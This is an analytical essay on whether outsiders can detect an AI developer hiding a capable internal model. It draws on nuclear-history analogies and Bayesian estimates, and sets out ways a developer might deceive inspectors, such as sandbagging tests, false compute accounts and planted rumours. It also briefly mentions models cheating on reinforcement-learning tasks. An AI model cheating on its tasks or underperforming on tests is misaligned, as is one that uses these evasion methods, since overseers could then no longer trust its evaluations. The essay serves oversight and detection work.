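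David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) describes how Flerov's unit was stationed in Voronezh, near the front, in early 1942. The university had moved out, but its library still had American journals, and Flerov went there to look for other physicists' responses to the discovery but found none. According to the Linda Hall Library, he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published anything on fission for two years. The war might explain a general fall in publishing, but it didn't explain well why one of the most active subjects in physics had disappeared. Flerov concluded that the work had become secret because it could lead to a bomb.

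Flerov wrote to his former supervisor, Igor Kurchatov, enclosing pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb, and got no answer. In April he wrote to Stalin. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* quotes his warning that once the West had a bomb there would be "no time to decide who was guilty" of neglecting the work. It is unclear whether Stalin saw the letter. One of Flerov's letters did reach the government's science official, Sergei Kaftanov, according to *Участие в атомном проекте СССР* (Дьяков and Гуревич, 2013), a history of the institute where Flerov worked.

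Flerov was right about the Americans, but he couldn't tell from the journals how far a project had got. He also suspected Germany, which had gone quiet too. In 1945 he joined a Soviet mission to inspect the German project and found that it had not come close to producing a bomb. The American project, surrounded by the same silence, had produced one in about three years.

He also couldn't tell how far the Americans had got. When he wrote to Stalin, nobody had yet built a nuclear reactor, and the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bomb, did not exist. He couldn't learn how they meant to build a bomb, either. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) lists three discoveries that physicists kept out of print in spring 1940: that carbon could slow neutrons enough to keep a reactor's chain reaction going, that a reactor could make plutonium, and that enough of the rare uranium-235 could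 be separated for a bomb.

The silence began even before there was a project to hide. Weart traces it to Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York who tried in early 1939 to persuade physicists to keep their fission results from Nazi Germany. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!", though he later agreed to hold back a paper. Szilard's group suggested that physicists send papers to journals as usual, to establish who made each discovery first, but ask the editors to delay printing. A French team under Frédéric Joliot refused, partly because they found it hard to believe that everyone else would keep to the agreement. The physicists' self-censorship became fairly complete only in 1940.

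The US Army did not set up the Manhattan Project until August 1942. Anyone who noticed the physicists' silence when it began and concluded that America was already building an atomic bomb would have been about two years early. The physicists were keeping quiet as a precaution, and many of them doubted that a bomb would work.

Szilard had made a similar inference himself, with more luck. In January 1939 a secretary at Columbia mistakenly opened a telegram from Paris saying that Joliot's experiments were secret. Szilard had little doubt that they concerned fission. Joliot's team was working on fission by then, but Weart points out that they had started only after the telegram's recipient left Paris, so the message was probably about something else. Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions for five years and assumed the secret was the one that worried him most.

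### Subscribers who moved to New Mexico

John W. Campbell edited *Astounding Science-Fiction*, which many physicists read. According to a popular story, he noticed during the war that a surprising number of subscribers were moving to the same remote part of New Mexico, and guessed that the bomb project was there.

The evidence for this story is weak and seems to rest on Campbell's own word. *John W. Campbell and his Los Alamos Subscribers*, a forum thread that tried to trace the story, found it in a comment on a website. One contributor thought it plausible because clerks changed addresses by hand and might have remarked on so many people moving to such a remote place. That doesn't show that it happened, and the story would have been easy to embellish after August 1945.

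Campbell's dealings with the censors are better documented. In 1944 he published a story about a uranium bomb that was accurate enough to bring security agents to his office. *John W. Campbell and his Los Alamos Subscribers* also quotes a *New Yorker* interview from August 1945, in which he described receiving a censorship notice about atomic energy. He had replied that his magazine had been printing stories about atomic bombs for years, so a sudden stop would look suspicious, and the Army agreed. Flerov had noticed that kind of sudden stop in scientific journals.

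In *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985), Richard Feynman told a first-hand story much like Campbell's. Security officers warned the physicists leaving Princeton not to buy their tickets to New Mexico at the small local station. Feynman reasoned that if everyone else obeyed, one ticket would do no harm, so he bought his there. The physicists had been shipping crates of equipment to the same place for weeks, and the clerk was pleased to have found the person all the crates were for. The clerk knew that somebody was moving a lot of equipment to New Mexico, but not what it was for.

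Intelligence agencies later tracked the movements of specialists more systematically. The CIA's *On Soviet Nuclear Scent* describes how American and British officers tried to find out which German scientists the Soviet Union was recruiting after the war. The Soviets were recruiting many hundreds of people for all sorts of programmes, which made the work difficult, but the officers established that well over a hundred technicians were recruited for atomic work. Their early results encouraged the US Air Force to start watching for a Soviet test two years before anyone expected one. The Air Force knew what to look for, but the recruitment could not show how close the Soviets were to a test.

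### A secret from whom?

People often cite the Manhattan Project as proof that a huge secret can last. At its peak it employed nearly 129,000 people, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, and the American public learned of it only when the US bombed Hiroshima. Harry Truman was vice president for almost three months without knowing what the project was for.

It was much worse at keeping the secret from the Soviet Union. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), which summarises Holloway's book, says that a spy in London reported Britain's decision to build a bomb in September 1941. By October, according to Дьяков and Гуревич, Soviet intelligence had the text of a British government committee's report on the subject. That was six months before Flerov wrote to Stalin. Later Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, supplied a sketch of the bomb, its dimensions,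 and a date for the first test that was only six days too early.

So Flerov's deduction may have made little difference. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, reviewing Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books in 1995, thought it unclear whether Flerov's letter would have had any effect without spies' reports. Even with those reports, Soviet leaders were slow to act. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the enemy had planted them to make the Soviet Union waste money on work with no future. In September 1944 Kurchatov, who by then ran the Soviet project, was still pleading with Beria for support, and described the "colossal development of this work abroad" in a letter now in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. The Soviet government gave the project unlimited money only after Hiroshima.

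The Soviet government also kept the secret from its own physicists. Kurchatov read the stolen reports but couldn't mention them to colleagues, so he presented their ideas in meetings and seminars as promising lines of research. A developer could likewise hide a model from the public for years while a foreign state read its internal reports. The public's ignorance of a model is therefore poor evidence that a determined rival doesn't know about it.

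### When outsiders assume the worst

Flerov compared the journals' silence with their past behaviour. Economists have instead studied why someone who could easily speak would choose not to. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers published in 1981, analysed a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it at no cost. The seller may stay silent but can't lie. The sellers with the best products prove their quality. Buyers then think less of those who remain silent, so the sellers with the next-best products speak up too. This continues until only sellers of the worst products have nothing to gain by speaking, and buyers take silence to mean that a product is among the worst.

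"Worst" here means whatever the sender least wants outsiders to believe. For a developer trying not to alarm competitors or regulators, that is a long lead of its internal models over its public ones. Suppose such a developer's best internal model is 2, 10 or 12 months ahead of its public one, and outsiders consider the three equally likely. Inspectors whom everyone trusts could confirm the true figure for free.

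| Gaps that would still go with silence | Outsiders' average estimate for a silent developer | Who would now rather let inspectors in |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 10 and 12 months | 8 months | A developer with a 2-month gap |
| 10 and 12 months | 11 months | A developer with a 10-month gap |
| 12 months | 12 months | Nobody |

At first, a developer with a 10-month gap prefers to stay silent, because outsiders estimate its gap at only 8 months. Once outsiders realise that a developer with a 2-month gap would have disclosed it, they raise their estimate for silent developers to 11 months, and the developer with the 10-month gap does better to prove the true figure. If everyone reasons this way, a developer that stays silent reveals that it has the largest gap.

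A developer that wants to impress investors would rather seem far ahead, so investors would take its silence as a sign that it had nothing good to show. A regulator could take the same silence as a sign that the developer was hiding a capable model. Both would have to guess which audience mattered more to the developer.

### Why the argument fails for hidden models

The argument assumes that disclosure itself does the developer no harm. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that if it does, for example by helping competitors, some good news stays private too. Suppose letting inspectors in would hurt the developer as much as having outsiders add 5 months to their estimate. A developer with a 2-month gap would still let them in, because 2 + 5 is less than 8, the outsiders' original estimate. A developer with a 10-month gap would not, because 10 + 5 is more than 11, the outsiders' estimate if it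 stayed silent. Outsiders could then conclude only that a silent developer had a gap of 10 or 12 months. If the harm were equivalent to 10 months, no developer would let inspectors in, and outsiders would keep their original estimate of 8 months.

The cost is real for AI developers, which is why Anthropic redacted so much of METR's report.

Ronald Dye identified another exception in 1985. Outsiders may not know whether the sender has anything to disclose. Suppose there is an even chance that the developer has no evidence it could show, perhaps because its tests have stopped working. That makes six equally likely cases, three with evidence and three without. Only a developer that has a 2-month gap and can prove it will speak. The other five cases look the same from outside, and their average gap is:

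(2 + 10 + 12 + 10 + 12) ÷ 5 = 9.2 months

A developer that could prove a gap of 10 or 12 months can now stay silent and look the same as developers that have no evidence. Outsiders will be somewhat suspicious of its silence, but they will still underestimate the gap.

Dye's exception fits AI well. Anthropic has admitted that its most concrete tests no longer register its models' improvement, so a developer might honestly have no figure to give. Applying the argument to a hidden model also raises a more basic problem. A company can prove that it has a strong model by letting someone use it, but that doesn't prove it has nothing stronger. An honest developer with a small gap would have to open nearly all of its computers to inspection to prove that the gap is small, so it may well stay as silent as one with a large gap.

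People also infer less from silence than the theory predicts. In the laboratory games reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), players who received no information guessed too generously about what the other player was withholding. Concealment can therefore work even when the theory predicts it will fail.

### Locks, travel limits and late papers

Leading AI developers became visibly more secretive in 2025. In March, *The Information* reported that some employees of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, could no longer travel abroad freely and had handed over their passports. The restrictions followed the worldwide success of its R1 model in January. They showed that somebody valued what the staff knew, but they were not a sign that the company had something better in reserve. In August, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had delayed its next model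 after failing to train it on Chinese-made chips.

The *Financial Times* had reported in April that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. A general rule like this makes any one missing paper less informative, because it would delay important and fairly minor results alike. To repeat Flerov's inference, an outsider would need to find a narrow subject that the company had stopped publishing on while it kept publishing on similar ones. Even then, the researchers might have given up on that subject.

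Restrictions on what colleagues may tell one another are more suggestive, because a company doesn't need them to guard a model that everyone inside knows about. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had limited access to sensitive projects, and that during o1's development staff could discuss the model in shared offices only with people cleared to know about it. That restriction did accompany a secret model, but the public learned of the restriction ten months after OpenAI had released an early version of o1.

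*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) says that in early April Anthropic made security a priority over other work, including research where necessary. It cut the number of people and programs with standing access to customer data or to systems holding model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, some researchers temporarily left pretraining or reinforcement learning, and product teams paused most new features.

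Anthropic gave three reasons. One was that Mythos was "capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers". The others were that the company's use of AI agents had outgrown its old controls and that its computing infrastructure was expanding quickly. An outsider who learned of the effort in April would have had good reason to think the company had a valuable new model. But Anthropic announced Mythos Preview that same week, and didn't publish this account until almost five months later.

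Outsiders would have found the effects hard to interpret. Customers could have noticed fewer new features, but a company short of money or chips might also release fewer. In April Anthropic also froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month, because too many of the tasks let models cheat or had other faults. An observer who heard only that researchers had stopped some usual work could easily have confused that freeze with the security effort.

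Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed a recent model's pretraining for security. The delay is stronger evidence than a new lock on a door, because a developer that delays risks falling behind fast-moving competitors. It suggests that Anthropic expected the model to be worth stealing, but it could not show how good the model was, since nobody had trained it yet. The spokesperson did not say how long the delay lasted, and the public learned of it only because the company mentioned it.

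### Theft is explanation enough

A developer has good reason to tighten security even if its best internal model is only slightly ahead of its public one. AI Frontiers reports that in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers designed their models. Model weights can fill terabytes, but anyone with unrestricted access can easily copy them. Competitors can also copy some of a released model's ability by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Keeping a model private prevents this, but a thief could still steal its weights.

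Theft can save a rival years. Carnegie Quarterly estimates that without espionage the Soviet Union could not have built a bomb before 1951 or 1952, but it tested one in August 1949. Leads in AI are usually months, so stealing a model would save less time. But it would also save the cost of training one, which AI Frontiers in 2025 put at close to $1 billion for a frontier model.

Ordinary security is therefore almost no evidence of a hidden model. Suppose a developer with a hidden model has a 90% chance of tightening access in a given year, and a developer without one has a 75% chance. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so seeing a developer tighten access would raise the probability that it has a hidden model from 5% to about 6%.

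Extreme security measures would be stronger evidence of a hidden model. RAND has defined five levels of security for AI models, the highest of which should withstand the world's best-equipped spy agencies. In 2025 Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as meeting the second level. AI Frontiers says that the fifth would be too expensive for any single company, and that cutting networks off from the outside world could slow research and deter recruits. If a developer with a hidden model had a 30% chance of adopting such measures, and one without had a 5% chance, the likelihood ratio would be 6, and seeing the measures would raise an initial suspicion of 5% to 24%. A developer without a hidden model might still adopt them because its government insisted or because it had just suffered a serious theft.

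Companies may also act before they know what their models can do. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter security for Claude Opus 4 while it was still working out whether the model was dangerous enough to require it under company policy. If a developer waits for certainty, someone might steal the model first. Precautions are therefore evidence of what a developer fears or hopes its model can do, and the developer may be wrong.

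Secrecy measures are most useful as evidence of when something changed. If investigators learned that a company had suddenly restricted access to one project in April, they would know which month's chip use and research records to examine first. They would still not know whether the project had worked or how far ahead of the public models it was. American physicists stopped publishing on fission five years before the first bomb exploded, and for most of that time even they did not know whether a bomb would work.

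## Could a developer lay a false trail?

A developer worried that its security and silence look suspicious could plant misleading evidence for outsiders to find. This takes more work than staying silent, because the false evidence has to be consistent with everything else outsiders can see.

### Hiding the real and showing the false

The American scholar Barton Whaley divided deception into hiding the real and showing the false, and found three ways of doing each. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Are We Deceiving Anyone* (1989) gives military examples of them. The last column of the table adds what a developer might do.

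| Method | Military example | What a developer might do |
|---|---|---|
| **Hiding:** masking, or making something invisible | Camouflage | Never mention the hidden model |
| **Hiding:** repackaging, or disguising it as something else | A warship that looks like a freighter | Describe the model's computing as ordinary research |
| **Hiding:** dazzling, or confusing the observer | "Noise" that drowns out telltale signals | Spread so many rumours that a true one gets lost |
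| **Showing:** mimicking, or making one thing imitate another | Fighters electronically disguised as slower aircraft | Present a weaker model as its best |
| **Showing:** inventing something new | Rubber tanks | Claim a breakthrough it hasn't made |
| **Showing:** decoying, or drawing attention elsewhere | A feint by a landing force | Publicise a different project |

Whaley thought masking was the best way to hide something and dazzling a last resort. Pappa and Dirie (2025) still use the scheme he developed with J. Bowyer Bell as a starting point for designing deceptions in cybersecurity.

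A careful observer checks sources against each other, so a deceiver has to make sure that no source the observer trusts contradicts the false story. This gets harder with more sources. If outsiders trust five independent sources, and a developer has a 90% chance of keeping each one consistent with its story, the chance that all five stay consistent is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The developer also needs feedback to tell whether anyone believes the story.

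Even a deception that people believe can backfire. During the Second World War, the British general Archibald Wavell wanted the Italians in Abyssinia to expect an attack from the south, so that they would move troops away from the north. The Italians believed the attack was coming, but they pulled back in the south and sent the spare troops north, where the real attack was planned. Dudley Clarke, who planned the deception, learned to ask generals what they wanted the enemy to do rather than think. A developer that convinced everyone it had fallen behind might get its competitors to relax, as it wanted, but it might also lose its best engineers to them.

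### An army group on the radio

In 1944 the Allies planned to land in Normandy, but they wanted Germany to expect the main attack at the Pas de Calais, the part of France nearest to England, and another in Norway. *Operation Fortitude* (Tavares, 2001) describes how they faked the evidence. They created a largely imaginary American army group in south-east England and put George Patton in command, because the Germans considered him the Allies' most capable general. Double agents reported the group's movements. A small radio team imitated the message traffic of more than 150,000 men, and the Allies put dummy landing craft in the estuaries in case a German aircraft got close enough to photograph them.

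The British knew a great deal about the people they were deceiving. By August 1940 every German agent in Britain was working for the British. The agents' German controllers sent them questionnaires, which showed what Germany already knew and what it was worried about. Most importantly, the British could read the Enigma messages in which German officers discussed the agents' reports. In what Tavares calls a "closed loop", they could then have an agent disown a report the Germans doubted, or have other agents add to one the Germans believed.

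The most trusted agent was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard with the code name Garbo, who claimed to run 27 sub-agents. He had invented all of them, and could blame them when a report turned out to be wrong. Just before the landings, the British let Garbo send a genuine warning, timed to arrive too late to help. This protected his reputation, and two days later he reported that Normandy was a diversion. Hitler saw the message on the evening of 9 June, and by the next morning had cancelled orders sending more troops to Normandy. Seven divisions that could have joined the battle stayed near Calais.

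The deceivers didn't cause all of this. A German agent in Stockholm, whom the British didn't control, happened to reach the same conclusion as Garbo at about the same time. The Norwegian part of the plan included false radio traffic, but the German listening units in Norway had moved to Finland to listen to the Russians. German troops stayed in Norway anyway, perhaps because Hitler had always feared an attack there.

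A developer controls far fewer channels than wartime Britain did. It can't turn every reporter's source into a double agent, keep satellites away from its buildings or write its suppliers' accounts. But it could easily check whether a deception was working. Epoch AI and METR publish their estimates and explain how they made them, so a developer can find out what careful outsiders believe, and why, without having to break codes as Britain did.

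### What India learned from a photograph

In late 1995 American satellites photographed what looked like preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran, in the Indian desert. Burr (2013) published declassified emails in which officials tried to make sense of the pictures. One official described the situation as "clear as mud". Some cables at the site seemed to change shape from one day to the next, perhaps only because the satellite had passed at a different angle. A dish there may have been for encrypted messages or for television.

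That December the American ambassador showed an Indian official one of the photographs and warned against a test, and none followed. The prime minister, Narasimha Rao, seems to have let scientists prepare for a test without deciding to hold it, so the analysts were right about the preparations but could not have told from them whether he would go ahead.

The government that came to power in March 1998 did want to test. According to Clark (2021), in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test*, India had learned from the ambassador's photograph which signs American analysts looked for. Crews at Pokhran now worked at night and put heavy equipment back in its usual place by dawn. The government kept the plan secret even from senior ministers, while its diplomats promised that there would be no surprise tests. On 11 May India set off three nuclear devices, and the United States had no warning.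 Best (1998), in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, is more cautious, saying only that the 1995 protest "may have" given India an insight into American methods.

India's precautions were only part of the reason for the surprise. David Jeremiah, the retired admiral who investigated, blamed Indian secrecy and American failure about equally. Only one analyst was regularly assigned to the problem. Satellite pictures could have given a warning, Burr writes, but nobody analysed them in time. When Jeremiah's team put ten analysts on the evidence for five days, they could piece together signs that something might be happening. American officials had also assumed that India wouldn't risk the economic damage of sanctions, although the ruling party had written of "inducting" nuclear weapons in its manifesto. Experts at an American weapons laboratory thought India's scientists weren't ready.

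India may also have used a decoy. Clark repeats a report that India made preparations for a minor missile test on the other side of the country look like preparations for a much more important one, and so drew the satellites away from Pokhran. Jeremiah told reporters that he wouldn't give the story much credence. The question is hard to settle, because the Americans' neglect of Pokhran would look much the same whether India had distracted them or they had been busy elsewhere.

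Jeremiah still thought the Americans had been right to use their evidence in 1995, because doing so probably prevented a test. Investigators of AI developers face the same dilemma. Publishing a method lets other people check it and puts pressure on the company, but it also shows the company which signs to remove next time. An investigator might therefore publish the conclusion and keep some of the indicators private.

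### Slow releases and low scores

A developer could release a series of modest models to make its progress look slow, and very few people would have to lie. Only those who chose what to release and those who used the hidden model would need to know that the developer had something much better. If customers asked why the next model was late, the developer could say, perhaps truthfully, that the model cheated on its tasks too often to be sold.

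An insider or an accident could contradict this story. Competitors could also contradict it by releasing much better models built with a similar number of chips, though outsiders might conclude only that the developer was badly run. The cost of the deception depends on how weak the public models are. A company with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion would lose $3.4 billion a year if 5% of its sales went to competitors. It would also have to keep people and chips working on products it knew were second-rate.

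Understating test results seems easier. A developer might leave out the hardest tests, choose conditions in which the model does poorly, or publish a false number. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test "sandbagging". Only the people writing the report have to agree to leave out a test, but publishing a false number also requires everyone who saw the real one to keep quiet.

Customers and outside evaluators can contradict a falsely low score for a public model by rerunning the test. For a hidden model, the best evidence against a false score would be inside the company. The developer needs accurate results to manage its own research, so it would have two sets of figures, and an employee could copy both. The developer might also face legal penalties if it gave the false set to investors or officials.

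Even an honest test has a weakness that a deceiver can exploit:

true ability ≥ ability shown in the test

Solving a problem proves that a model can do it, but a failure may only mean that the model needed better instructions or more time. An evaluator who suspects sandbagging therefore has to try many ways of getting a better result and can never be sure of having found the best one.

### An innocent account of the computing

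If outsiders ask what a very large computing bill is for, the developer can use "research" as a cover story without lying. Outsiders could subtract the known work from the total, but the result would be too imprecise to show that anything is wrong.

A more detailed false account would be riskier for the developer. Suppose the developer said that most of its new chips were serving customers. The staff who allocate chips would know this was false, and the finance department might notice that sales hadn't grown to match. A cloud company that sold the same model could check the claim against its own figures. If inspectors asked for records, the developer would have to invent computing jobs that matched its power use, its bills and its customers' requests, and each invented job would give the inspectors something else to check.

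The easiest way for a developer to mislead outsiders is to say very little, but this becomes much harder once somebody has the right to ask questions. An agency that can demand details may learn more from how a company tries to supply them than from its first answer.

### Crying wolf on purpose

A developer could try to discredit future warnings by spreading false stories that its AI had begun to improve itself. If a real employee later gave a warning, people would take it for more hype.

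The effect could be large. Suppose that in any given year there is a 50% chance that an insider at a company with a hidden model posts a true but unsupported warning, and a 5% chance that a similar false rumour appears at any company, with or without such a model. The chance of seeing at least one such post is then 52.5% if there is a hidden model and 5% if there is none. The likelihood ratio is 10.5, so a post would raise an analyst's suspicion from 5% to about 36%. Now suppose that false rumours appear in 90% of years:

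likelihood ratio = (1 − 0.5 × 0.1) ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.06

The same post would then leave the suspicion at just over 5%, even if every word of it was true.

Two or three people with anonymous accounts could do this for almost nothing. The developer might not need them, since enthusiasts already post a steady stream of exaggerated claims about AI. But the plan has the same flaw as Wavell's. A developer hides its lead partly to keep competitors and officials calm, and rumours of runaway AI could alarm them before they learned to ignore such stories. If anyone traced the rumours to the company, people would ask why it had spread them. A listed company could also break the law if false stories moved its share price.

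False rumours can keep a real warning from getting attention, because a newspaper or an agency that receives many messages has to decide which ones to answer. But if outsiders can test the warning, for example because it comes with solutions no public model could produce, the rumours won't discredit it.

### Pretending to be ahead

A developer may also want people to believe in a lead it doesn't have. Investors might pay more for its shares, good researchers might join, and a competitor might give up a race it thought it had lost. Fortitude relied on this kind of exaggeration. In May 1944 the Germans counted 79 divisions in Britain when there were 52, which made a second landing after Normandy seem quite possible.

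Bluffing can provoke a rival as well as deter one. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. His boasts fed American fears of a "missile gap", which helped to speed up the United States' missile programme even though the Soviet Union was behind. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25.

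A developer bluffing about a highly capable internal model would need its executives to make the claims and its staff not to contradict them. Hundreds of researchers would know that the model didn't exist, and any of them could say so. The bluff would carry little risk at first, apart from the legal risk of misleading investors, but it would become harder to maintain once people expected to see the product.

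An analyst has to consider bluffing and hiding together, because the same evidence can fit either. Suppose the analyst sees a 5% chance that a company is hiding a large lead, a 10% chance that it is faking one, and an 85% chance that it is doing neither. Then an anonymous source describes an astonishingly capable internal model.

| What the company is doing | Chance before the leak | Chance of such a leak | Chance after the leak |
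|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding a lead | 5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Pretending to have a lead | 10% | 90% | 45% |
| Neither | 85% | 10% | 42.5% |

On these invented figures, the leak makes a hidden lead more likely, but it raises the likelihood of a bluff even more. A reader who dismissed every such story as advertising would usually be right, but would miss the rare real lead, the case that matters most. Believing every story would send money to the developers who tell the most convincing ones, and might frighten their competitors into cutting corners on safety.

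Asking for a demonstration would be of limited help. A company hiding a model would refuse to show that it could solve problems chosen by outsiders, and so would a bluffing company that couldn't solve them. A successful demonstration would rule out a bluff with no real capability behind it, but a company could still make its model look more reliable than it was by showing only the successes. When OpenAI published its mathematics papers in October, outsiders could estimate that the model had failed on about nine problems in ten only because the company said how many it had tried.

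It may be more useful to compare what a company tells investors with what it tells officials. A company exaggerating its capabilities will probably drop hints to investors when it needs money. If it also wants to avoid regulation, it has reason to sound far ahead to investors and ordinary to officials. It will have trouble doing both if officials read the documents it gives investors.

### Can anyone fake physical evidence?

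Physical evidence can be faked, although people sometimes assume that buildings, heat and electricity can't be. The cost of a convincing fake depends on how closely observers can look. The Allies' dummy landing craft of 1944 worked because German aircraft could rarely get near them. A soldier standing on the beach would soon have recognized them as fakes.

A developer could, in principle, exaggerate its computing power by filling a building with electric heaters. Running 100 megawatts of heaters for a year would use 876,000 megawatt-hours, which would cost about $53 million at an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour. A real site of that size might hold 50,000 H100s, worth $2 billion at an assumed $40,000 each. The electricity would cost less than 3% of the price of the chips, though the developer would also have to pay for the building, the cooling equipment and the grid connection. The fake would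 look convincing to someone who measured only heat and power, but no chipmaker would have sold the developer the chips, and anyone who walked inside would see the heaters. Understating computing power is harder, because a developer can't easily make a data centre full of working chips look idle.

Large physical fakes are possible, but they are expensive or easy to expose on a closer look. A deceiver can often do better by leaving the evidence alone and letting people misread it. In 1914 a German general attacked the Belgian fortress of Liège with about 20,000 men drawn from five different army corps. The Belgians took prisoners from all five and wrongly concluded that they faced all 150,000 men in those corps, so they withdrew the infantry protecting the fortress.

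India could not have hidden its nuclear tests of 11 May 1998, because seismographs abroad recorded the explosions, but people still disagreed about what the recordings showed. Burr notes that India put the combined force of the three explosions at slightly over 55 kilotons, while some Western scientists estimated 10 to 15. India also announced two more tests on 13 May, which foreign instruments didn't detect. A new data centre leaves even more room for argument, since its owner can truthfully say that it serves millions of customers.

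## How much would the remaining signals prove together, and how soon?

A developer can explain away one suspicious sign more easily than several at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst initially believes there is a 5% chance that a company has a hidden model, then watches the company for a year.

| Sign | Chance with a hidden model | Chance without one | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
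| Nine months without a major release | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| No more papers on one narrow subject | 50% | 25% | 2 |
| An employee tells a reporter about a project closed even to senior staff | 40% | 10% | 4 |

All three signs appear. If they are independent, the analyst can multiply the ratios:

3 × 2 × 4 = 24

Together, the signs raise the probability from 5% (odds of 1 to 19) to about 56% (odds of 24 to 19). The strongest sign alone would have raised it only to 17%.

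Independence here means that one sign doesn't make the others more likely, either among companies with a hidden model or among companies without one. That assumption is more likely to fail among companies without one. A company that has just found a thief in its network might delay a release, stop its researchers publishing and lock down a project in the same month, even if it has no hidden model. If that possibility cuts the joint ratio to 5, the probability is only about 21%.

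Even a rare shared cause can greatly weaken the combined evidence. If the three signs are independent, a company without a hidden model shows all of them in 0.5% of years and a company with one does in 12%, a ratio of 24. Suppose instead that a security scare happens in 2.3% of years and always produces all three signs, while each sign remains as common overall as before. The figures become 2.6% and 13%, and the ratio drops to about 5.

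An analyst may therefore learn more by looking for a single innocent explanation for all three signs than by finding a fourth. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) recommends Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, an intelligence method in which analysts list the rival explanations and check each piece of evidence against all of them.

### A meter, a filing and a person

Several signals from one source can share that source's mistakes. Suppose five employees each tell a reporter that their company has an astonishing model, and each account has a likelihood ratio of 2. If all five have used the model separately, the combined ratio is 2⁵, or 32, and a 5% suspicion rises to 63%. If four of them are repeating what the fifth told them, the combined ratio is still 2, and the suspicion rises to about 10%.

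Power readings, company filings and employees' accounts can all be misleading, but seldom for the same reason. A faulty meter doesn't make an accountant add up wrongly or an engineer misunderstand a test. A company that wanted to falsify all three would also need help from different people. But using different sources protects only against shared errors. A real security scare could still raise a company's costs and prompt its employees to talk.

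Several sources can also prove only a limited amount if they all confirm the same fact. A satellite picture, a meter reading and a supplier's accounts might make an analyst certain that a company has built a vast new data centre. The likelihood ratio for a hidden model would still be barely above 1, because companies without one build such data centres too. Outsiders need at least one source that gives evidence about what a model can do, such as a leaked test result that they can check.

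Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checking for international agreements: security features inside chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, power meters and other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. They want every layer to help answer four questions. Did the developer describe its declared work truthfully? Do the declared models have the properties that the rules require? Are known data centres doing undeclared work? Are there any hidden data centres? A cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors have a 90% chance of finding a hidden data centre but only a 20% chance of noticing undeclared work in a known one, a cheat will use the known one, and the chance of detection will be 20%.

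### How often would honest companies look guilty?

An analyst who watches several companies for years will eventually see some strange coincidences. Take six developers watched for five years, or 30 company-years, and suppose that none has a hidden model. The chance that at least one of them shows all three signs in the same year is:

1 − (1 − 0.005)³⁰ ≈ 14%

With the occasional security scare, the yearly figure is 2.6% and the chance rises to 55%. The alarm would also miss most hidden models, because a company that has one shows all three signs in only 13% of years.

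False alarms become much more common if the analyst decides afterwards which signs matter. Suppose each of 12 possible signs has an independent 20% chance of appearing at an honest company in a given year. Three signs named in advance would all appear in 0.8% of years, but at least three of the 12 would appear in 44% of years. Noticing afterwards that three oddities about a developer fit together is therefore very little evidence that it is hiding something.

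An analyst who insists on a fourth sign before raising an alarm will miss more hidden models unless they watch more signs or wait longer. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) models a similar problem for a company that catches disloyal staff with honeypots, which are decoy files or systems that honest employees have little reason to open. If the company requires more suspicious acts before accusing anyone but still wants to catch the same share of real culprits, it has to change the number of decoys or watch for longer. Either change can give innocent staff more chances to open one by mistake, so requiring more acts does not guarantee fewer false accusations.

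Searches for unknown buildings would also turn up many innocent ones that look similar. Cryptocurrency mines, for example, also use power day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten mention that the US government has identified 137 of them, some with a capacity of up to 500 MW.

A probability of 21% means that about four in five alarms are false. That would be a poor basis for a fine, but enough reason to question the company or interview some of its staff.

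### Would the evidence arrive in time?

The three signs in the example would appear over several months. Suppose the analyst notices the missing papers after six months, the employee talks after eight, and nine months pass without a release. If the analyst treats the signs as independent, their suspicion is about 10% at six months, 30% at eight and 56% at nine.

The next table compares the delays of different kinds of evidence, counted from the day the company starts using its hidden model. The warning left is the time until public models would match that model if they kept improving at their normal pace. The last column supposes instead that the hidden model makes the company's research five times as fast, so that its lead keeps growing:

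lead when the evidence arrives = starting lead + (research speed − 1) × delay

| Evidence | Delay | Warning left, 3-month lead | Warning left, 12-month lead | Lead by then, if it started at 3 months and research is five times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New buildings | None, visible before use | 3 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| Quarterly accounts | 1–4 months | 2 months at most | 8–11 months | 7–19 months |
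| A leak, if 1,000 people know | 8 months | None | 4 months | 35 months |
| Public estimates of each developer's chips | 8–9 months | None | 3–4 months | 35–39 months |
| An accident that outsiders trace | 20 months | None | None | 83 months |

The delay for accounts comes from Anthropic, which published its figures for July to September at the start of November. The delay for chip estimates comes from Epoch AI, which in September 2026 published estimates of developers' chips as of the end of 2025. For leaks and accidents, the delay is the time until the chance of exposure reaches 50%. This uses the earlier assumptions of one leak per thousand insiders a year and four accidents a year, of which outsiders trace one in ten. If only 50 people knew the secret, the chance of a leak would take 14 years to reach 50%.

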